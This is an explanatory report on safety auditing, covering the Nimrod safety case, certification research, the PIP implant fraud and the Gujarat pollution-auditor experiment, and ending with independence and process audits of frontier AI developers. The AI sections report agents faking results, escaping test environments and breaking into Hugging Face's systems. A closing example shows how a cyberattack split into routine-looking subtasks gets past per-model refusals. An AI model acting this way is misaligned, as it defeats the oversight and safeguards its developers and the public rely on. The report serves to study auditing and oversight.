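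BAE Systems, a defence company, and a team from the Ministry of Defence had prepared the safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Nimrods had flown for 30 years, and Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the report's finding of a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway". The work became a paperwork exercise to confirm that assumption. BAE gave the ministry the impression that it had finished when roughly 40% of the hazards were still open, and QinetiQ did not properly check whether the evidence supported BAE's judgements. The main faults were therefore in competence and evidence. A more useful analysis would have started by asking how a Nimrod could catch fire. Thirty years of flying could not show this, especially for an ageing aircraft that had been modified.

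### Whether the regime reduces risk

An operator could fairly object that public inquiries study only the cases where precautions failed. If an auditor finds a faulty valve and the company replaces it in time to prevent an explosion, no inquiry follows. Inquiries therefore show how audits can fail, but not how often they do.

Suppose that auditors examine 1,000 sites and give 900 of them favourable reports. Over the next ten years, six of those 900 sites and four of the other 100 have major accidents. The sites with unfavourable reports are six times as likely to have an accident, so the audits are informative, even though most of the accidents follow a favourable report and an inquiry into each would probably criticise the auditor harshly.

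A fair test also needs evidence from sites that did not have accidents, such as statistical comparisons of sites with and without certified safety systems. HSE's evaluation of the British offshore regime offers some evidence of another kind. HSE compared estimated risks before and after planned improvements at 13 installations whose safety cases included enough figures. Total expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19.

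That large fall is a forecast based on the operators' own risk figures, not a count of lives saved. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of it, and it depended on the companies completing the work they had planned. HSE said the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause, since companies had been making their own changes after Piper Alpha. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 said the main influence was the Cullen report, which had proposed the regulations, so the survey cannot clearly separate the two influences.

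HSE's review records are more direct evidence that outside scrutiny led to changes. By March 1995, its assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before HSE would accept their safety cases, and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. In response, operators installed or modified equipment and improved the fire protection of escape routes, among other changes. In a sample of the issues, almost 45% concerned engineering, 40% the analysis of hazards and only 15% management systems. This suggests that much of the value of a safety case came from having engineers check the technical argument, which an auditor who looked only at management procedures would not have done.

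HSE's evaluation put the regime's cost to industry at about £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Many managers complained about the paperwork, but 72% of the workers surveyed said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. Their confidence is encouraging, but it doesn't measure risk. HSE was also evaluating its own regime, although it hired Aberdeen University to do the surveys.

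The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has a longer record. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Before a submarine can dive without restrictions, auditors must check documented evidence that the parts that keep water out and let the vessel surface meet their specifications. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one at sea since then, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Better designs and training probably account for part of the improvement, but it is hard to believe that the programme had no effect. SUBSAFE has a narrower task than most safety management systems, because it concentrates on one kind of disaster and on equipment that engineers can inspect and test.

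In 2018, thirty years after Piper Alpha, HSE warned that some North Sea operators had come "perilously close to disaster", according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*. These operators worked under the safety case regime, so an accepted safety case did not guarantee that they had their gas under control.

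## Whether a sound system means sound results

Several of the companies in those accidents had passed audits of their safety systems. The auditors may have done poor work, but the accounting professor Michael Power offers a more worrying explanation. He argues that people often take reassurance from audits that reveal little about results, even when auditors do what their profession expects. *The Audit Society* (1999) describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, in medicine, teaching and the environment as well as accounts. Power argues that auditors cannot meet people's expectations of all these audits, which often harm the organisations being audited.

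### Power's argument

Applied to process audits, the argument has five steps:

1. Results are often expensive or impossible to check directly.
2. Auditors therefore check the organisation's own controls, and rely on the results if the controls seem sound.
3. The organisation makes itself auditable by producing records that an auditor can check.
4. These records can come apart from what people actually do, which researchers call *decoupling*. A hospital might have a complete set of handwashing records while nurses on a busy ward skip the sink.
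5. The auditor approves the records and the public feels reassured, but nobody has found out whether the results are good.

One of the sharpest replies to Power's thesis is *There is no such thing as audit society*, by the accounting historian Josephine Maltby (2007). She examines the 1994 paper in which Power set out the thesis and complains that he never defines an audit. He says that what different audits "really" are matters less than how people use the idea, which lets him treat a company audit and a hospital audit as examples of one thing. Maltby adds the example of a Scottish school project in which children audit their own snacks. Her objection is serious because audits differ in ways that affect the argument. For example, an auditor who watches a gas detector being tested learns something that they could not learn from reading the test certificate.

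### How well the steps hold

Some results are easy to check directly. A factory can measure what comes out of its chimney, and a laboratory can cut open a breast implant and analyse the gel. Other results are harder, since nobody can check every transaction in a large company or wait for a plant to explode to find out whether it was safe. But when a direct check is cheap, examining only the controls is a choice, and the auditor can't justify it by saying that the results are too hard to check.

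The shift towards controls also fits the history of company audits, though auditors kept checking figures. Maltby finds Power inconsistent because he says that financial auditors promoted the audit of systems, then says a page later that they dislike the checklists those audits depend on. She also doubts that other fields simply copied the financial audit. The English Exchequer was auditing royal officials in the twelfth century, long before limited companies existed.

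Power thinks that organisations produce records for auditors, and even that an organisation's performance is reduced to whatever an auditor can check. Maltby replies that the rules behind the records have other uses. British electrical standards, for example, help to identify products that could electrocute people. The bakery's oven log also had a use beyond the audit, because the manager needed it to work out which batches to doubt after the thermometer proved wrong.

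Keeping records can still lead organisations to focus on whatever is easiest to record. A case study in the REF, Britain's official assessment of university research, summarises Power's later work on risk management before the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that companies gave more attention to risks that were easy to audit than to difficult and complex ones, and neglected the risk that trouble at one firm would spread to others.

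Decoupling certainly happens. In one extreme case, offshore inspectors found complete quality documents for a fire detection system that did not exist. However, the argument establishes only that records can differ from practice. Power's conclusion that audits give comfort without knowledge follows only if decoupling is common and auditors miss it.

Maltby thinks he assumes this instead of showing it. She points out that he leaves out the people who would benefit from better audits, such as creditors and employees who could have limited their losses with an earlier warning. Audits also sometimes produce unwelcome knowledge. In a 1997 audit that Nike paid for, the accounting firm Ernst & Young reported lethal dangers to workers at a Nike supplier in Vietnam. The public learned of the report through a leak, so the example supports Maltby on what auditors can find but not on what they tell outsiders.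 In the mid-nineteenth century, small shareholders in Lancashire cotton companies chose amateur auditors from among themselves and relied heavily on the audited accounts, which local newspapers printed.

Maltby also cites Christopher Hood and colleagues, whose study of public-sector management in eight countries found that audit had not become dramatically more important. They called the thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable." In other words, someone who looks for evidence only where auditing has grown or done harm will conclude that this is the general pattern.

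Power accepted part of this criticism early. In *The audit society – second thoughts* (2000), he said that many of his claims needed further empirical support and that more research was needed to show that the audit explosion was not just a British phenomenon.

Maltby ends by calling the thesis "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable." That fury may explain why so many doctors and academics liked the thesis, but it doesn't show whether audits are informative, and she offers little evidence that they are. Power seems to be right that a favourable audit can mean very little, though only a comparison of results can show whether it usually does.

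### Better organisations or better results

Suppose that factories with a safety certificate have 3.2 injuries a year per 100 workers, and factories without one have 4.5. The certified factories look 29% safer. But well-run factories find it easier to pass the audit and may be keener to apply, so they might have been safer anyway. This is *selection*. To separate it from the *effect* of certification, a researcher needs the earlier figures:

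| Injuries per 100 workers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified factories | 4.0 | 3.2 | −20% |
| Other factories | 5.0 | 4.5 | −10% |

The certified factories were already 20% safer before they had a certificate. If they had then improved by 10%, like the others, they would have ended at 3.6. They ended at 3.2, about 11% lower, which is a reasonable estimate of the certificate's effect. Even that could be too high, because a factory might apply for a certificate just after hiring a better safety manager, who would have reduced injuries anyway.

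A company choosing a supplier can use the whole 29% difference, since it wants a safe supplier, however the supplier became safe. A government considering whether to make the certificate compulsory should use the 11%, because careless factories would then have to get certificates too, and the part of the difference that came from selection would disappear.

### What researchers have found about certified organisations

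Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with those that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Those that survived also grew faster in sales and employment, and their injury rates fell slightly, although the total cost of injuries did not.

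Matching removes the differences that the researchers could see in their data, but not all the others. For example, an ambitious manager might seek a certificate but would have expanded the company without it. Higher sales are also weak evidence of better products. Many large buyers deal only with certified suppliers, so a newly certified company could gain those customers without changing anything it makes.

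For ISO 14001, the environmental standard, researchers can measure results more directly. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed more than 3,000 American facilities that count as major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others did, even after the researchers controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and legal record and tried to allow for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join. A companion paper on nearly 3,700 facilities (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) concluded that certified facilities also obeyed the law better than they would have without joining. The "weak swords" in the title are the standard's weak monitoring and punishment, which make any improvement rather surprising.

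Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, list four other studies, from 2005 to 2015, that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance. They suggest that some heavy polluters may get certified to reduce public pressure and avoid inspections. At these facilities, certification could do little to reduce pollution, or could even accompany an increase. If so, selection works in both directions, and an average over all facilities could hide real benefits at some and cynical use of the certificate at others.

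Aravind and Christmann (2011) tested decoupling directly by separating facilities that had implemented ISO 14001 well from those that had implemented it badly. As Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains, the poor implementers had put little time or money into maintaining their environmental systems, and their environmental performance did not differ significantly from that of uncertified facilities. The good implementers performed better than uncertified facilities, but certified facilities as a whole did not perform significantly differently from uncertified ones.

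This is good evidence for Power's fourth step. Good and poor implementers held the same certificate, so an outsider who knew only that a facility was certified had little reason to expect it to pollute less. But the result also counts against dismissing management systems altogether, because the facilities that took the system seriously did better. Some of their advantage may again be due to selection, since a company that maintains its environmental system carefully is probably careful about other things.

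The most recent large study, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel's *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024), examined OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001. The standard requires only processes and procedures, so the study is a fair test of whether certifying them is related to injuries. According to an earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, the study combined confidential records from some of the world's largest certifiers with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. BSI's *Do Management Systems Really Improve Health and Safety Performance?* puts the safety gain at 20%. BSI sells these certificates, and it extends the result to ISO 45001 "by inference" from data on the older standard.

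Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found improvements after certification in a sample of 211 manufacturers listed on American stock markets. The firms did better than expected on safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profit. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. This is mildly encouraging for hazardous industries, because small faults tend to combine into large accidents under those conditions.

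In a much smaller comparison of six Iranian companies, three of them certified to OHSAS 18001, researchers did not find lower injury rates in the certified years. Safety improved after certification at only one of the three. But with so few companies, the researchers could easily have missed a 20% improvement.

On this evidence, certified organisations probably do somewhat better on average, at least on safety. The results for pollution are mixed, and nobody has cleanly separated the effect of certification from the tendency of better-run organisations to seek it. A certificate therefore gives a buyer some reassurance about results, but not proof that they are good.

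These studies also measure fairly common outcomes, such as injuries and emissions. They don't establish that certification prevents explosions or fraud, which are much rarer. The control reports that Rice and Weber studied often gave no warning of serious misstatements.

### The PIP breast implants

Averages help even less when a manufacturer sets out to deceive its auditor. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a southern French company, made silicone breast implants and sold them in dozens of countries. European law at the time let manufacturers of such implants choose a procedure in which a *notified body*, a private certifier designated by a government, examined the product's design and audited the manufacturer's quality system. PIP chose this procedure and hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

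The approved design used a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel that it mixed from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times over about ten years and announced every visit beforehand. It never inspected the company's business records or asked anyone to examine the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told the police that his staff hid the evidence before the auditors came.

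In March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, French regulators inspected the factory, found the unapproved gel and stopped sales. By then, several hundred thousand women had PIP implants. A British expert group under Sir Bruce Keogh, the medical director of the National Health Service, concluded in 2012 that the implants were about two to six times as likely as other implants to rupture or leak. It did not find that the gel was toxic. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

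PIP fits most of Power's argument well. The company had a quality system and produced the records its auditor wanted to see, and surgeons and patients took comfort from its certificate even though the implants contained the wrong material. But the argument's first step does not fit, because checking the result would have been easy. A laboratory can analyse the gel in a few implants for a tiny fraction of what they sell for.

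An auditor could have compared gel purchases with implant production without opening any implants. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, so it needs 30 tonnes of the approved gel. If its invoices show that it bought only 10 tonnes, most of the gel in its implants must have come from somewhere else. A dishonest manufacturer could forge the invoices, as the managers of McKesson & Robbins did, so the auditor should also ask the gel's supplier how much it sold to the factory.

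### What the law required of the certifier

The EU Court of Justice considered whether TÜV Rheinland had a duty to make such checks. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, sued the certifier for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected the purchase records and the implants. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the directive on medical devices required.

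In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), decided in February 2017, the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine the devices or the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to carry out its obligations. The court also held that the notified body's work is meant to protect the people who eventually receive the devices. Whether those people can claim damages if the notified body culpably fails in its duties depends on national law.

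A certifier that announces its visits and reads only the documents it is shown will come across few warning signs, so its duty to act on them will rarely require it to look further. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because it saw no warning signs that should have led TÜV Rheinland to investigate.

A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that judgment in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the Court of Appeal held in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Arguments continued afterwards over which women could claim and how much they should receive. TÜV Rheinland has maintained throughout that PIP deceived it too and that it met its obligations, which could both be true if those obligations were too light.

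The EU has since made notified bodies' duties stricter. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, they must audit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. For implants and other devices in the highest risk class, the rules also provide for checking the quantity of materials a manufacturer bought or produced against the number of devices it finished. These are still mainly process audits, but PIP would have found them much harder to pass.

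### When a process audit is informative about results

A favourable report is informative if organisations with good results are more likely to receive one than those with bad results. Suppose that half the manufacturers in an industry make sound products, and that 90% of those pass an audit. If 80% of the others pass too, a pass raises the chance that a manufacturer's products are sound from 50% to only about 53%. If 30% of the others pass, the chance rises to 75%. A high pass rate among good manufacturers is therefore not enough, because the audit must also be hard for bad ones to pass.

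Whether a sound system means sound results depends first on whether its controls affect those results. An auditor can learn about bread from an oven's temperature log because the effect of heat on dough is well known. If nobody knows whether a safety procedure prevents the harm in question, an auditor who confirms that people followed it learns almost nothing about safety.

The auditor also needs evidence that the organisation can't prepare in advance. Unannounced visits, confirmations from suppliers, and private conversations with night-shift workers make it harder to hide gaps between the documented system and actual practice. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that who chooses and pays the auditor also matters.

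Testing even a few results is very useful when the fault is common. If half of a manufacturer's implants contain the wrong gel, a laboratory that analyses five at random will miss the problem only about 3% of the time. If one implant in a thousand is faulty, it will miss the problem more than 99% of the time, and the customer has to rely much more on the manufacturer's controls. Process audits are therefore most necessary when faults are rare, but their conclusions are also hardest to confirm then.

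Readers learn more from an audit report that describes how well the system works, and which parts of it do not work, than from an ISO certificate.

Finally, someone has to compare past audits with what happened later. Researchers could do this for injuries and emissions because governments collect the figures. Disasters are too rare for such a comparison, so the nearest substitute is to check whether well-rated sites do better on leading indicators, such as the share of valves that fail their tests. This would show whether auditors can recognise working precautions, but not whether those precautions would be enough to prevent a disaster.

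## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Unannounced visits and laboratory tests are of little use if the auditor would rather not find problems. In many markets the auditee hires the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

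An auditor is independent *in fact* if only the evidence and the criteria influence the conclusion, and independent *in appearance* if a sensible outsider who knew about the auditor's ties to the auditee would still trust the conclusion. An auditor can have one without the other. The baker's sister might audit the oven log fairly, but the supermarket would be unwise to rely on her report. A stranger whom the bakery has secretly promised a job looks independent but isn't. The supermarket has to judge largely by appearances because it can't see what influenced the auditor's conclusion.

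The most obvious threat to an auditor's independence is being paid by the auditee. The hope of repeat business adds to the threat, because one bad report could cost the auditor many years of fees. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

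Selling consultancy to the auditee gives an auditor more income to lose, and may also leave it checking its own advice. When staff move between auditor and auditee, they may go easy on former colleagues or on a company they hope to join. Finally, even an unpaid auditor may depend on the auditee for access to records, buildings or software, and may fear losing it.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. The private auditors had to visit three times a year, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But the plants hired and paid the auditors directly, at an average price of about $480, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Some auditors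 evidently did not take all the measurements, and the regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

Duflo and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed under the old rules. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
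- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits *back-checks*.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the back-checks received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

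Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the colleges measured at the same plants. The figures below, worked out from their estimates, give the share of readings within the legal limit:

| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks | Difference |
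|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Auditors under the old rules also placed suspiciously many plants just inside the limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Under the new rules, auditors still put 39% of plants in this range, against 14% in the back-checks, so some auditors were probably still making up figures.

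Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones. The improvement therefore didn't come merely from attracting more honest auditors.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fifth of a standard deviation is about 41 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. The reduction came mainly from water pollution, and the researchers found no clear change in air pollution.

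The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them remained over the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator mostly kept closure warnings and power cuts for extreme violations. It used them in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those to readings up to one and a half times the limit. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings lowered the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

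Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the benefits could shrink over time, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

The regulator kept the experiment's main idea. According to 3ie, which funded the study, the regulator's leaders approved changes to the scheme in 2012, and the January 2015 revision cited the findings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, adds that the new guidelines require random assignment of auditors. The regulator's adoption of these changes does not show that the permanent system works as well as the experiment did.

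### Which part of the package worked

Every plant under the new rules got all four parts, so the randomized experiment can measure their combined effect but not the effect of each one. There were too few plants to test each part alone.

The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. The accuracy bonus started only in the second year, and the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. That timing is consistent with the bonus having an effect, though something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks also seem to have mattered on their own. Auditors working under the old rules reported more accurately after they learned from a recent visit that someone might check them too.

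Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since an auditor could pocket the extra money and keep inventing readings. With random assignment alone, some auditors' fees would still have been too low to cover the measurements. With back-checks alone, plants could still have hired auditors with a reputation for leniency. These are plausible economic arguments, not results of the experiment.

The experiment also tested an output audit. Gujarat's auditors described each plant's equipment and recommended improvements, but the researchers checked only the pollution readings. A college could sample the same chimney again ten days later and calculate the error in the auditor's reading. Paying a bonus for accurately judging whether managers take safety seriously is much harder, because two competent auditors can disagree. Taking the choice of auditor away from the auditee seems likely to help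 in process audits too, but the accuracy bonus would need a different measure of accuracy.

### What supply-chain auditors record

Many large companies pay for audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories, but these audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a standard on working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

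*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit, such as child labour, unpaid wages or blocked exits. The study compared different audits of the same factory, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories, such as their industry.

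Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did, about 5.9 instead of 6.5. They recorded 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited that factory before. Teams that included women recorded about 6% or 7% more violations than all-male teams. Teams recorded about one more violation when their best-trained member had taken seven more courses in auditing skills. More experienced teams also recorded more violations, although each extra year of experience added less. Neither a graduate degree nor an unannounced visit made a clear difference.

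Unlike the economists in Gujarat, Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they could not tell how many violations the auditors missed. They also did not assign payment at random. But buyers nearly always decided who paid, and interviews suggested that they did not base the decision on a factory's record, so the 8% difference is more likely to be an effect of payment. It is much smaller than the change in Gujarat, though the studies measure different things. In the study by Short and colleagues, the same company did all the audits, and a factory's payment may matter less if the buyer is still watching.

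Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party directly hires the auditor. That seems too strong, since buyers paid for many of the audits in this data, and national audit offices have long examined ministries that did not choose them.

### Comparing the remedies

Rotation, which makes the auditee change auditors after some years, prevents familiarity from building up. The supply-chain results give some support to rotating individual auditors, but changing the whole firm is less promising if the auditee picks the replacement. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but auditors there still wrote false reports because the next auditor also wanted to be hired. Rotation also wastes auditors' knowledge of their clients. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books.

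Banning auditors from selling consultancy to audit clients removes one source of income and stops them from checking their own advice. Rice and Weber found that companies reported fewer control weaknesses when they paid their auditor more for other services, which gives some support for a ban. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted the other services that auditors could sell to audit clients. However, under a ban, an auditor can still lose the audit fee by being strict.

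Pooled fees stop the auditee from paying more for a favorable report. They work poorly if the auditee still chooses the auditor, because the auditee can then reward leniency with more work. Having a regulator assign the auditor prevents this, but it depends on the regulator being competent and hard to influence, and on having enough qualified auditors to assign.

Inspections give auditors a reason to work carefully no matter who pays them, provided the inspectors look closely enough. The PCAOB's inspectors mainly read the auditor's files, whereas Gujarat's back-checkers went to the plant and measured the pollution again. Repeating the measurements is better at exposing invented evidence. Gujarat could punish false reports even under the old rules, but the threat did little to deter auditors when hardly anyone checked their reports.

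The combination of assignment, pooled fees and repeat measurement has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from one state and one kind of audit. A government that can adopt only some of these remedies should probably start by taking the choice of auditor away from the auditee and checking some of the auditor's work, because the other measures do less to change whom the auditor has to please.

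### Who pays for AI evaluations

Organisations that assess frontier AI models get their money from a mixture of philanthropy and payments from the developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Apollo Research, which tests mainly for deception, has received both. Commercial testers such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs face the usual conflict of interest of an auditor whose client pays it. METR, a non-profit, says it took no payment from OpenAI for its 2026 review of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software.

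METR removes one important threat to its independence by refusing payment, but it still needed OpenAI's permission to see internal records. Brundage and colleagues note that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and have a lot of influence over the terms. An evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may not get access to the next model. The contracts are usually confidential, so readers often can't tell whether the developer had a say in what the evaluator tested or published.

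The field is also small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised evaluation organisations and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. This makes strict auditor rotation difficult and means evaluators and developers often recruit from the same group of people. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move in either direction, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor.

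They also list other ways to pay for audits:

- Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk.
- A regulator could run a pool of money for audits.
- Large business customers could pay, especially in high-stakes industries.
- An industry body or independent organisation could collect a levy from all developers.

Insurers, business customers and industry bodies each have a weakness as the party that chooses or pays the auditor. An insurer's financial interest ends at the policy limit. If the policy covers losses up to $500 million, a $50 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $500 million one. Business customers care most about the products they buy and may not want to pay for an audit of how a developer uses unreleased models internally. An industry body that collects a levy could come under the influence of the companies that fund it.

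A levy or pool could raise enough money without costing developers much. A 0.2% charge on $50 billion of industry revenue would raise $100 million a year. By comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with over 100 technical staff, reports annual funding of £66 million.

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but there is so little evidence that they call for more research and do not recommend any one model. Their caution seems right. The paper's many authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, organisations that could benefit from a larger market for audits.

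None of these payment models would by itself solve the problem of access. If a levy funded METR but OpenAI could refuse it access, METR would still have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. An evaluator can be much blunter when the developer must give some auditor access and does not choose which one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, The Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary sympathetic to the three, people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

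Two of the three linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face review. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

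OpenAI disputes this account. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. It said publicly that it remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the three researchers' open letter, which included continuing to work with them.

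The public statements don't show who is right. OpenAI has not said exactly what information the researchers mishandled. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who shares secrets outside the agreed channels, but it could also use a rule against doing so as a pretext for removing a critic. METR's findings about the Hugging Face incident don't help decide between these explanations.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they could still make later audits less informative. Employees who don't know what their former colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible. The three researchers said in their letter that the firings had already had this chilling effect, though they are not neutral witnesses. Auditors of a company's safety processes rely heavily on interviews, so they would be hampered more by guarded employees than the auditors in Gujarat,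 who could measure chimney emissions directly.

A partial remedy is to agree in writing, before an audit starts, which subjects employees may discuss with the auditor and how they should handle secret material. If the company later accused an employee of saying too much, someone else could judge the accusation against that agreement.

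## The case for auditing an AI developer's safety processes

Most outside assessments of frontier developers concentrate on what their models can do and, increasingly, on whether the models tend to deceive people. According to Brundage and colleagues, assessors pay comparatively little attention to how the companies manage risk. A process audit would examine how a developer decides what to test, who can stop a release, how it protects its models from theft, and whether staff follow these arrangements in practice. The argument for such an audit has four premises:

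1. Severe risk comes from the whole organisation, including its unreleased models, its own use of AI and its security.
2. Model evaluations go out of date quickly and cover only what somebody thought to test.
3. A developer's governance and controls change more slowly than its models, and auditors know how to examine them.
4. A developer that follows good processes is less likely to cause a disaster.

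The first two are fairly easy to support. The last has the least evidence behind it, although the argument depends on it most.

### Risk outside the released model

A developer can cause harm with a model that no customer ever uses. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had built a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. It had no plans to release this model. METR later investigated how Anthropic uses AI in its own research and found that unreleased models were behind much of the recent speed-up, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. (Outsiders cannot check this in detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found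 most informative.)

Developers' internal use of AI agents can go wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes an earlier METR report on agents inside four large developers. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or escaping test environments.

An evaluator who tests only the released model can assess it correctly and still be wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, which means treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. They describe four kinds: portfolio blindness, non-compositional safety, boundary mismatch and configuration drift.

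In *portfolio blindness*, the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. Anthropic has filters that stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. But it did not run them on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. An evaluator who tested the filters only on the public product could have found them working throughout that period.

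*Non-compositional safety* means that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose a model refuses to help with cyberattacks in an ordinary chat. The developer then connects it to software that splits a job into small tasks and gives each to a separate copy of the model. One copy lists the computers on a network, another looks for outdated programs, and a third moves files. Each task looks like routine IT work, so no copy refuses, but the tasks together amount to a break-in. Assessing the model alone can also overstate the risk, because strong controls can make a model with dangerous abilities fairly safe to use.
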